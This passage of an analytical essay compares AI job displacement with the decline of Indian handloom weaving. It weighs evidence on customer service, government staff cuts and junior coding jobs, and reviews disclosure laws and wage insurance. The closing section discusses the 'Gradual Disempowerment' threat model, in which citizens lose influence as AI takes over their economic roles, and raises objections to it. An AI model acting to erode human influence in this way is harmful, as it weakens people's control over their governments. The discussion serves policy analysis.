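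Renewals after the discounts end will also be informative. Agencies had little reason to turn down software at a dollar, so high use in 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence of its value. From October 2026 they pay half price for each use of OpenAI's models, and a steep fall in use would suggest that much of the earlier use was not worth paying for. Continued use is harder to interpret, because an agency that has lost the people who used to do the work may keep paying for lack of an alternative. Renewals are therefore most informative at agencies that kept enough staff to do the work without the software.

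Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI must give GSA data on usage and savings, with a checkpoint after one year. If GSA publishes the figures, the first proper data on paid use would be available in about October 2027.

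## How to tell the causes apart

Historians of Indian cotton still disagree about causes after more than a century, partly because a fall in the number of weavers looks much the same whether machines, employers or governments caused it. They have made the most progress by using comparisons where the explanations predict different results. Seven of these comparisons also work for AI. Each can mislead, so a conclusion is safer when several of them support it.

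### Full cost at equal quality

The most direct test of technical superiority is to compare what each side spends to make the same product, leaving out taxes and subsidies. For cotton, this covers the wages and raw cotton that go into a piece of cloth. For AI, it covers what the AI company spends to run the attempt, plus the cost of checking, repairs and any damage from missed errors. Researchers would need the running costs, records of how long staff spend checking, and a blind comparison of the finished work. The running costs are the hardest to get, since AI companies rarely publish them.

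Even with good cost figures, a comparison can misidentify the cheaper producer if it assumes the wrong staffing levels. Nagar calculates that if British and Indian cotton mills had both staffed their machines as Indian mills did, British costs after 1890 would have been about twice as high as Indian ones. Lancashire still sold cloth in India because its mills used far fewer workers per machine. A cost estimate for AI can be wrong in the same way if it assumes the amount of supervision needed in a well-run trial for an office where the AI needs much more.

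### Markets the winner does not control

British import duties didn't apply in West Africa, so Lancashire's success in selling cloth there is better evidence of cheap production than its success in London or Calcutta. The equivalent market for AI is buyers under no government pressure, such as small firms choosing between a freelancer and a program. Testing this would require data on prices and rates of use among these buyers, for the same software that government agencies use.

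Power at home can still affect sales abroad. The Company underpaid Bengal's weavers for cloth, some of which merchants resold in West Africa. This made Indian producers look more competitive there than they were. Similarly, AI sold below cost with investors' money may be cheap everywhere, so success in a neutral market doesn't prove that it could win at full price.

### Timing against policy dates

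If a policy caused a loss, the loss should follow the policy. Britain had cut its duty on Indian cottons to 10 per cent by 1832, but British purchases did not recover, which suggests the duty was not the main obstacle by then. Applying this test to AI requires monthly figures for vacancies and hiring in each occupation, and exact dates for interest rate rises, tax changes, mandates and the release of new models.

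Much of the dispute over young workers is about timing. Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, find that American vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. In Sweden, according to ProMarket, vacancies began falling in April 2022, immediately after the central bank's first rate rise. Vacancies in highly exposed occupations fell by about 12 per cent more than others, but there was no clear further drop after ChatGPT's release.

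So something other than ChatGPT started the decline, though it may not have been interest rates alone. ProMarket reports that exposed occupations are no more sensitive to interest rates than others, so it is unclear why a rate rise would hit them harder. AI may also have had a later effect, which a test of when the decline began would not detect. Swedish employment records show that by early 2025 the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5 per cent relative to the number in less exposed occupations at the same employers.

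Knowing when a policy began also helps little if we misjudge what it did. Arthi and colleagues found that India's interwar tariffs increased imports from Britain, even though they look like protection against Lancashire.

### Other products and other places

Cotton and jute mills in India operated under the same colonial government. Calcutta's jute mills beat Dundee's while Bombay's cotton mills struggled against Lancashire, so colonial rule alone can't explain Bombay's difficulties. To tell the causes apart for AI, researchers can compare different jobs at one employer, or the same job in countries with different laws. They need hiring records by role and seniority, and records of who uses AI.

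Denmark and the United States got the same chatbots at about the same time. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* rules out effects larger than 2 per cent on Danish earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. This suggests that some of the trouble in American occupations exposed to AI comes from conditions specific to the United States, although an average for all Danish workers could hide losses among beginners.

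Places also differ for reasons unrelated to the cause under study. During the American Civil War the price of raw cotton at Liverpool rose from under 7 pence a pound to more than 31, and many Indian weavers permanently gave up weaving to grow cotton. One reason they left was that farming paid better, so attributing the whole loss of looms in their districts to British cloth would overstate its effect.

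### After the support ends

A product that sells only because of a subsidy or a ban on its rivals should lose customers when the support ends. British cotton output grew much faster after Parliament repealed the Calico Acts in 1774 than before, which suggests that its sales did not depend only on protection. Researchers could run a similar test on AI by tracking use and staffing before and after a discount ends, preferably among customers whose discounts end at different times.

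Passing the test doesn't prove that the support was unnecessary. Juhász found that the French regions protected by the Napoleonic blockade still had more mechanised spinning decades later, but they had built much of it while the blockade protected them.

An industry that has lost its advantage may also take a long time to disappear. Nagar notes that Dundee's jute makers invested almost nothing new in their industry after 1890 but kept producing because their mills and machines had no other use. Data centres have few other uses too, so their owners might keep selling AI below its full cost for years after they stop building new ones.

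### Whether anyone could refuse

In the late seventeenth century, French and Dutch buyers on India's south-eastern coast paid about 10 per cent more than the English, and weavers broke their contracts to sell to the highest bidder. Bishnupriya Gupta, in *Competition and control in the market for textiles*, describes how the East India Company introduced legal penalties after 1770, so weavers who secretly sold to other buyers risked prosecution and a fine. These penalties restricted the weavers, but Indian customers could still buy whatever cloth they liked.

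With AI, too, it helps to ask separately whether the worker, the employer and the customer could have refused it. The evidence includes contracts, mandates and the share of customers who choose a person when the price and the wait are the same. A choice on paper may be worthless, for example if customers can phone a person but nobody answers. But compulsion doesn't prove that a product is bad, because a government can also require people to use something that works.

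### Who pays for the failures

Gupta gives an example from May 1776, when thread was expensive and the Company's advance did not buy enough of it to make cloth of the required quality. The Company accepted 600 pieces and rejected 900. Weavers could once sell rejected cloth to other buyers, but the Company had restricted such sales and made weavers replace the rejects, which put them further into debt. Much of the cost of the Company's low prices therefore never appeared in its accounts.

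An employer's savings from AI may be overstated for the same reason if customers or remaining staff have to deal with the AI's mistakes. To check this, researchers need records of repeat calls, refunds, complaints and unpaid time. They need the same records for the staff the AI replaced, because staff also make mistakes that customers have to deal with.

### When two causes work together

These tests can show that more than one cause was at work, but dividing the job losses between them is harder. Suppose better AI alone would have led a government agency to cut only 20 posts, because few offices would have chosen to use it. A mandate to use the older AI would have cut 30, because that software could do only part of the work. With both better AI and a mandate, the agency cuts 70 posts, 20 more than the separate effects combined, because the mandate brings the better software into every office.

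| | Posts due to better AI | Posts due to the mandate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI comes first | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Mandate comes first | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Average | 30 | 40 | 70 |

Whichever cause is counted second gets credit for the 20 posts that needed both. Averaging the two orders splits those 20 equally. Economists call this average the Shapley value, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, and it is a reasonable way to divide a total when there is no reason to put either cause first.

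The average does not predict what would happen without one of the causes. Without the mandate, the agency would have kept 50 more posts, not the average of 40, and without the better AI it would have kept 40 more, not 30. Those savings add up to 90, more than the 70 posts the agency cut, because removing either cause saves the 20 posts that were cut only because both were present. The average doesn't measure blame either. The agency can observe only the total of 70, so it would have to use similar agencies that had better AI or a mandate, but not both, to estimate that AI alone would have cut 20 posts and the mandate alone 30.

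Causes can overlap instead of reinforcing each other. If better AI alone would have cut all 70 posts, and the mandate alone would have done the same, the average gives each of them 35, yet removing either one would save no posts. Indian weaving in 1880 was close to this, because either British or Indian mills could have taken the market for plain cloth. Trade explains about a tenth of the missing jobs in the order Nagar's simulations used and nearly all of them in the reverse order. The average, a little over half, would mislead anyone deciding whether to keep out British cloth.

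### Customer service

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report an unusually good experiment. In August 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers on its shopping site Taobao into two groups. One group answered all its chats. The other supervised an AI agent that dealt with standard problems, while answering the remaining chats itself. Together they handled about 680,000 chats.

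Chats became shorter, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem. But customers gave much lower ratings to the chats that the AI agent could handle. When the agent passed on a problem that was too hard for it, the workers kept up the quality. When it passed on a customer who was already annoyed, they wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution, so customers bore some of the harm from the agent's failures. The workers also had more attention for the chats that the agent couldn't take. Across all chats, service got faster without a material change in quality.

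Fewer than a tenth of the chats were suitable for the agent, so even a perfect agent could have replaced only a small part of the work. Today's agents can probably handle more. The experiment involved no job cuts, and the gains depended partly on having people available to take over from it.

The evidence supports the claim that AI answers routine questions better than workers do, which is enough to displace some of them, but not the claim that it does the whole job better. Klarna's return to hiring and the Commonwealth Bank's reversal suggest that employers who cut beyond the routine work were often acting on a forecast of what AI would be able to do. Shoppers and bank customers can usually go elsewhere, and there is little sign that governments pushed these companies to cut.

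### Government offices

The tests are clearer for the American staff cuts of 2025. The orders to cut staff didn't depend on any comparison between AI and the workers. The IRS soon had to start rehiring, and taxpayers, who had no other tax agency to turn to, bore much of the burden. In Britain, the target for cutting administration budgets came before the trial results for Copilot.

Political decisions therefore best explain these cuts, and AI was at most a reason to expect that agencies could cope. It is still unclear whether AI will keep the posts from coming back, because the discounts on AI software have only started to run out.

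### Junior software jobs

Programming offers the best evidence so far on the private sector. Many large companies store their code on GitHub, which in January 2023 started selling them Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 companies that were already GitHub customers. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.) Each company had scheduled a contract review before Copilot went on sale. Big companies find it much easier to buy software at such a review than at other times, so those with early reviews could more easily buy Copilot early, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

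This solves a problem that affects most studies of firms. Companies that chose Copilot, for example, were already hiring faster than others before it existed. When Raymond and Dillon simply compared buyers with non-buyers before and after ChatGPT's release, buyers' hiring fell by about 10 per cent while their technical workforce grew by about 7 per cent. Someone could therefore read the same data as evidence that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them.

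A year after its review, a company was about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for a review, and it hired 7.6 per cent fewer technical staff a month. If Copilot explains the whole difference in hiring, its effect on companies that bought it because of the review must have been much larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that quarterly hiring at those companies fell by 29 per cent, with a margin of error from a 61 per cent fall to a 9 per cent rise.

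The pattern is more convincing than the headline figure. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 per cent at these companies, but hiring of experienced ones did not clearly fall. Hiring of accountants did not fall, and contract reviews before Copilot went on sale had no effect on hiring. The number of people leaving did not rise.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Iscenko and Millet's finding that vacancies for junior and senior staff in exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since 2022. Raymond and Dillon's result is compatible with this, because they also find no general fall in junior technical hiring. The fall they do find is concentrated in the junior roles that involve the most coding, such as software engineering.

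Technical hiring across the companies in the study fell by 29 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Copilot accounts for 10 per cent of that fall if only the effect of reaching a review is counted. It accounts for 51 per cent if every company that bought Copilot reacted as strongly as those that the review prompted to buy. The true figure probably lies between the two.

Raymond and Dillon can't tell whether Copilot made programmers faster or managers merely expected it to. Their estimates imply that a company prompted to buy Copilot had perhaps 8 per cent fewer technical staff a year later than it would otherwise have had, though this figure is also very uncertain. An effect of that size is consistent with real gains in speed, since studies of coding tools across several firms have found that they speed up programmers by 10 to 30 per cent.

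State power may have caused the rest of the decline. Raymond and Dillon mention changes in the tax treatment of software development, and the United States restored the more generous rule in July 2025, just after their data end. If the tax was holding back hiring, junior hiring should have recovered since then, and more at American companies than at European ones.

So AI caused part of the fall in junior coding jobs at large companies by leading employers to choose to hire fewer beginners. The evidence doesn't yet show that AI did the beginners' work as well as they would have.

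### Is AI another Manchester?

Two Indian commentaries compare AI with Lancashire's cotton mills but use different parts of the history. Mukherjee writes about productivity and doesn't mention colonial policy. He compares the drop in the labour needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton, from 50,000 hours to 300, with what AI could do to India's $250 billion outsourcing industry.

His numbers show how far apart the two cases were in 2024. The spinning figures imply that output per hour rose about 167-fold. He cites a McKinsey estimate that AI cuts the time it takes to write code by 35 to 45 per cent, which implies a 1.5- to 1.8-fold rise. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the gains researchers have measured on the job so far are much smaller than those in spinning. He also dates the defeat of Indian textiles to 300 years ago, but the Company's purchases were close to a peak then.

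The comparison is still useful because outsourcing relies on low wages, as Indian weaving did, and labour-saving machines make low wages matter less. Suppose a task takes ten hours and a programmer costs $50 an hour in America and $10 in India. Sending the work to India saves $400. If an AI system costing $20 cuts the work to one hour, the task costs $70 in America and $30 in India, so sending it abroad saves only $40. That may not cover the cost of managing a distant team.

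In this example the Indian programmer loses the work despite having the same AI as the American one. Raymond and Dillon looked for such a shift of work away from India at 4,509 companies with staff there. They estimate that technical hiring fell by about 6 per cent in India and 3 per cent in the companies' home countries, but the margins of error are so wide that the difference is little evidence of a shift.

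Gupta and Singh (2026) focus more on power in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Transformation*, a paper for India's EGROW Foundation. They argue that India once supplied cotton and bought back cloth, and now supplies data and buys back AI. They call this the "Digital Drain", after Naoroji's theory, but accept that it works through data and dependence on foreign platforms, not tariffs and trade monopolies.

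They are right that much of the profit goes abroad and foreign companies set the terms. But cotton shipped to Lancashire was cotton that Indian spinners could not use, whereas an AI company that copies Indian data leaves the original where it was. Naoroji's drain was also largely tax money for which India got little in return, while an Indian firm that pays for an AI subscription gets a service and can cancel it.

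The biggest difference between then and now is foreign rule. In 1856 the American economist Henry Carey complained that India had "freedom of trade all on one side". The India Forum contrasts this with the belief of British free traders such as Richard Cobden that open markets would help India develop. Under British rule, India could not choose its own trade policy. Today it makes its own laws on tariffs, labour, data and government purchasing.

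Still, independence doesn't remove all foreign power. Britain once banned the export of spinning machinery, and the American action against Anthropic's models in June 2026 also cut off foreign users. A country that relies on another's AI could lose access to it, although it can find other suppliers more easily than an Indian mill owner could have in 1820.

The cotton comparison also understates how hard it could be for workers displaced by AI to find other work, because cotton was a single trade. Machines were not taking over farm work when spinning and weaving declined, so some families could live off the land, though often badly. AI can do parts of many office jobs at once, so a call centre worker who retrains as a bookkeeper may find the same software doing parts of that job too.

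The comparison with textiles is also too reassuring about the machines. A spinning mule could only spin, and power looms left patterned cloth to the handloom weavers, but AI companies keep extending the range of work one model can do. Gupta and Singh say that AI-driven machines can already copy the complex patterns of Varanasi's silk weavers at a fraction of the cost, though they give no figures. Some buyers will still pay for handmade cloth, but few clients care whether a person does clerical work such as typing invoices.

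## What each cause implies for governance

A remedy aimed at the wrong cause may have no effect. A ban on selling AI below cost would not have kept the IRS staff who left because of orders to shrink the agency. Open bidding for government contracts won't help a junior programmer whom a private company decided not to hire.

### If AI does the work better

If AI does a job at a lower full cost, banning it makes customers pay more for the same thing. The remaining choices are who gets the savings, how to help the people who lose work, and how fast to let the change happen.

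Wage insurance is one way to share the savings. It pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. Lori Kletzer and Robert Litan proposed in *A Prescription to Relieve Worker Anxiety* (2001) that it cover half the loss for up to two years. Suppose AI saves an employer $30,000 a year on a $50,000 job, and the worker finds another job at $40,000. The insurance costs $5,000 a year, a sixth of the saving. The worker still loses $5,000 a year, rising to $10,000 a year when the payments stop.

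The United States has tried wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over who lost jobs to foreign trade. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) found that eligible workers went back to work sooner than slightly younger workers who were not eligible. But wage insurance does not help graduates who never get a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure.

Somebody also has to pay for it. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) reports that New York state senator Michelle Hinchey first proposed a tax on companies that replaced workers with AI, but dropped it after people kept asking where the money would go. Such a tax also requires proof that AI caused each job loss. A tax on profits avoids that problem, but a country that buys its AI from abroad may struggle to collect it from the sellers.

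### How independent India slowed the machines

Governments can also slow the change, as India did with cloth. Nagar knows of no technology that the colonial government blocked, and points out that limits on technology came after independence, under elected governments.

In 1950 the government reserved some kinds of cloth, including many coloured saris, for handlooms. It then taxed mill cloth to raise money for hand weavers, and from the mid-1950s it largely stopped mills from adding looms. The CIA's *India's Cotton Textile Industry* describes a licensing system that favoured small, labour-intensive producers. According to the Indian parliament's Estimates Committee (1962), the policy for village industries aimed to provide "immediate and permanent employment on a large scale".

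By official figures, the mills' output of cotton cloth fell from 3.4 billion metres in 1950–51, about four-fifths of the total, to 1.9 billion in 1990–91, about an eighth. In 1974 the government nationalised 103 failing mills, though old machinery and bad management had also hurt them.

Much of the market went to small workshops with power looms, which the policy wasn't meant to help. They escaped most of the limits on mills and paid less tax. India had about 24,000 of these looms in the early 1950s and more than a million by the 1990s. The workshops also got yarn meant for hand weavers. The government made spinning mills pack part of their yarn in hanks, the loose coils that handloom weavers use, but workshop owners could buy the hanks and rewind them. Enough yarn was diverted that the government wanted the amount measured, which was one purpose of the National Institute of Public Finance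 and Policy's *Hank Yarn Diversion to the Powerlooms and Analysis of Yarn Price Fluctuations*.

Roy (1998), in *Development or Distortion?*, disputes the common view that government policy was the main reason the workshops grew, and stresses India's huge supply of cheap labour. If Roy is right, the mills would have lost much of their weaving even without the restrictions, so these did less harm than their critics think and also did less good.

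Hand weaving remained a large employer. Official censuses counted about 6.5 million weavers and helpers in 1995–96 and 3.5 million in 2019–20. These totals include part-time workers and people who only prepare yarn, so they are not comparable with Nagar's figure of 2.1 million full-time weavers in 1940. Protection probably saved some of these jobs, but patterned cloth had kept its market without protection before 1940.

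Customers also lost out. India's output of cotton cloth fell from about 15 metres per person in 1960–61 to 12 metres in 1980–81, though synthetic cloth made up some of the difference.

A limit on AI in large call centres could fail in the same way, by moving the work to small contractors who use the same software. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the work, whoever does it, which is much harder to enforce.

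### If employers or markets are the cause

American competition law is a weak tool against AI sold below cost. Since a 1993 Supreme Court ruling, anyone challenging below-cost prices has had to show that the seller is likely to recover its losses later by charging more. That is hard to show while several AI companies are competing for the same customers.

The law works better against powerful buyers of labour. In 2022 a judge stopped Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster because the merger would have lowered what publishers paid authors. Similar cases could protect translators and illustrators from a merger of their main clients, but not from clients who each decide separately to use AI.

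In the earlier example, taxes led an employer to choose a $44 machine over a $40 worker. Taxing labour and equipment equally would reverse that choice, but employers would still choose AI where it is far cheaper than a person.

Bargaining could help in cases that competition makes worse. In an earlier example, an employer replaced a worker earning $30 an hour, who could earn only $20 elsewhere, with a machine costing $27 an hour. If the employer and worker had agreed on a wage of $25 instead, the employer would have saved $5 an hour rather than $3, and the worker would have lost $5 rather than $10. But an employer can also use the threat of replacement to cut pay when the machine doesn't work.

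Dockworkers on the American west coast made a deal of this kind in 1960. Their union let employers bring in machinery, and the employers paid about $5 million a year towards early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The deal mainly protected fully registered dockworkers, and casual workers got much less. This seriously limits such deals as a response to AI, because no union bargains for the beginners whom employers decide not to hire.

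### If the state is the cause

When a government plans to cut staff because it expects AI to do their work, the obvious remedy is to require it to test the software against those staff and publish the results before cutting anyone.

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software to decide which claimants had committed fraud, and it cut about a third of its staff. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports that 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings the software made alone were wrong. Staff had some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44 per cent of those findings were wrong. The staff may have seen different kinds of cases, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but even a small trial would have exposed an error rate of 85 per cent.

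The 44 per cent is also a reason for caution about the right to appeal to a person, which does little good if that person has no time to look at the case or no power to overrule the software. California now bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers (Dent, 2026, *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*). The law protects workers from dismissals decided by a machine, but it doesn't stop a manager from dismissing them because a machine can do their job.

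Open tenders alone would not have prevented the one-dollar deals, since a company can bid a dollar in a tender too. The buyer has to compare prices over the whole period of use. Suppose one seller charges $1 per user in the first year and $600 in each of the next two, while another charges $300 every year. The first seller is cheaper in the first year but costs $1,201 per user over three years, compared with $900 for the second.

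One objection to compulsory trials is that a six-month trial may test a model that is already out of date. Agencies can reduce this problem by keeping the test cases and running them again on each new model. Another objection is that governments may decide on cuts before the results are in, as Britain did with Copilot, so a trial protects jobs and services only if the agency has to wait for the result.

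### Making employers give a reason

All of these remedies work better if governments know why jobs disappeared, and American lawmakers have begun asking employers. The laws and bills below apply different tests for what caused a job loss.

| | Status | Who must report | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notice | In use since March 2025 | Private employers with 50 or more full-time staff, for large layoffs | Technology "contributed" |
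| Connecticut layoff notice | In force since October 2026 | Employers filing federal layoff notices | "Related to" AI or other technological change |
| California SB 951 | In force from July 2027 | Sites with 75 or more staff, for large layoffs | Caused "in whole or in substantial part" |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed in June 2026, awaiting the governor's decision | Businesses with more than 50 staff, and all public companies | "In full or in part" |
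| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | In committee | Public companies and federal agencies | "Substantially due to" AI |

New York's notice rule has the weakest legal basis. According to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), the governor told the labour department to add the question about AI to its form, but the legislature never changed the statute. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) treats the answer as compulsory, while the National Law Review thinks employers may reasonably wonder whether it is. They may also wonder whether AI has to be the only reason for the layoffs. An employer can therefore leave the box empty, as every employer did in the first year, and it would be hard to prove the answer false.

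Connecticut's test is much broader, so an honest employer will often have to say yes. A company that wants to impress investors can also say yes, so the answers won't separate AI washing from real displacement. The law firm Ogletree notes that the duty applies only to employers who must file federal notices, meaning those with 100 or more employees.

California requires employers to disclose more. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), they must list the number and type of jobs, the tasks that AI will take over and the kind of system involved. The state will publish summaries every quarter. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the size thresholds and penalties stayed the same. A mass layoff still means 50 or more people at one site within 30 days, so a company could dismiss 49 people on 1 March and 49 more on 1 April without filing anything.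 The penalty is at most $500 a day, or $30,000 over the 60-day notice period, which is trivial for a company saving millions.

California's law also covers tasks that "will be automated", so employers can file the same notice whether their AI already works or they only hope it will. An early draft required employers to report when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, and gave displaced workers the first chance at other jobs in the company. Legislators removed both provisions. On hiring, the final law only calls for a report from the state by January 2028.

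New York's newer bill, *An Act to amend the labor law* (New York State Senate, 2026), does cover unfilled jobs. Employers would estimate each year how many people they displaced, hired or chose not to replace because of AI. The fine is for failing to report, and employers have 90 days to correct a violation, so they could easily avoid the fine by submitting a low estimate. Even honest estimates will vary. If AI lets ten people do the work of twelve and the company doesn't replace two who retire, one manager might report two lost jobs and another none. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, makes a similar objection in the National Law Review, arguing that most AI tools make workers more productive and don't replace them directly.

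Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the federal bill in November 2025. The bill tracker PolicySoup lists it as still in committee (*AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, 2025), and Giella reports that members of both parties introduced a version in the House in June 2026. The bill would require quarterly figures on layoffs, hiring, unfilled positions and retraining, and it is the only one of the five that clearly covers federal agencies such as the IRS.

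The U.S. Congress's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) is also easy to avoid, and its text contains no penalty. The Act counts an unfilled position only if someone held that position during the previous quarter, so a company could leave a job empty for six months and then abolish it without reporting anything. A company could also end its contract with an outside call centre without reporting the lost jobs, because it has to report only the people it lays off itself.

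Better questions would be when the AI started doing the work, how much of it the AI does now, and how many people the employer has since hired for the same tasks. Labour departments could check some of the answers against the payroll records that employers already file for unemployment insurance. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, suggests that New York get data on AI use from the AI companies instead. Employers would find that data harder to distort, but it wouldn't show who lost a job.

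### When help depends on proving the cause

The United States has already tried helping workers only if they lost their jobs for a particular reason. In 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered retraining and income support to people displaced by imports. Workers had to show both that tariff cuts were the major cause of the rise in imports and that the imports were the major cause of their job loss, and nobody qualified for the first seven years.

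In 1974 Congress relaxed the test, requiring only that imports had "contributed importantly" to job losses. By 1980 around half a million people were receiving payments. A recession and a crisis in the car industry explain part of the increase, but a programme that helped nobody in the 1960s could not have responded to them under its old rules. Congress cut the benefits in 1981.

Access also depended on how officials read the law. The Labor Department turned away programmers whose jobs had moved abroad because it did not regard software as an "article", the word the law used for imported goods. It dropped this reading in 2006 after losing in court. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found that some investigators approved many more petitions than others. Because the department assigned cases roughly at random, Hyman could compare similar workers who did and did not get help.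 Those who did earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years. An earlier official evaluation, using a weaker comparison method, found that participants earned less than similar non-participants.

Most people hurt by imports never got this help. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) found that where Chinese competition was stronger, spending on disability insurance rose by more than thirty times as much as spending on trade assistance. In July 2022 the programme's legal authority lapsed and the department stopped approving new groups.

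Retraining programs for workers displaced by AI could work worse than those for workers displaced by imports. Imports leave customs records, but the best evidence that AI replaced someone is usually inside the company. A worker might lose the right to retraining because the employer left part of a form blank.

### Should the cause matter at all?

People who think the cause of displacement shouldn't matter can point to this record. A 55-year-old who loses a job has the same rent to pay whether the reason was software, a merger or a minister's decision. When two causes work together, as at the agency that cut 70 posts, there may be no correct answer about which one caused a particular person's job loss. Kletzer and Litan wanted wage insurance for displaced workers regardless of why they lost their jobs.

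The main objection to a programme for everyone who is laid off is cost. Announced job cuts that employers blame on AI are less than 1 per cent of American layoffs, so such a programme would have to consider more than a hundred times as many people as one limited to those cuts. The bill would grow by less than that, because many of them quickly find jobs that pay as well and would receive nothing. The cause of job losses also affects whether voters will pay for help. Congress created trade assistance partly to win support for cutting tariffs, on the argument that a government owes something to people who lose their jobs because of its policy.

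The other side of the dispute is more concerned with accountability than with payments. If a minister can describe a budget cut as technological progress, nobody asks who chose the cut. Compensation may not settle the grievance if Hai is right that anger over lost trades fed the boycott of 1905.

Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different decisions. Individual workers shouldn't have to prove what displaced them to get help, since they rarely have the evidence and the test shuts many of them out. Laws on competition, taxes and government purchasing do need a judgement about causes, but for whole industries or agencies, where comparisons are possible. However, helping workers regardless of cause can make it easier for an employer or a government to leave others to pay for its bad decisions. Severance rules like China's partly address this by putting the cost on the employer.

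Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason in *Gradual Disempowerment* to worry about power even if every displaced worker gets help. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did this work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have less reason to listen to citizens, who could gradually lose influence without anyone seizing power. On this view, even generous payments to displaced workers would be secure only if those workers could make the state keep paying them.

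One objection is that people can have influence without being economically necessary. Pensioners do little paid work but are among the most powerful voters in many countries. India's hand weavers got far more protection after 1947, when mills could have made much of their cloth, than under the Company, which badly needed their work. Norway is a democracy even though much of its revenue comes from oil. But it was one before it found oil, and Indian weavers got the vote from a state that still needed its people in general, so neither case shows what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone.

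A second objection is that being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment. The Company needed Bengal's weavers so much that it punished them for selling to anyone else. Workers gain power from being needed only if they are free to refuse, which is a reason to protect the right to organise as well as the number of jobs.

The argument also describes a future that is still some way off, since taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls supply more than four-fifths of American federal revenue. If that share fell steeply, and what citizens can demand from the government did not rise to match, that would be early evidence that Kulveit and colleagues are right.
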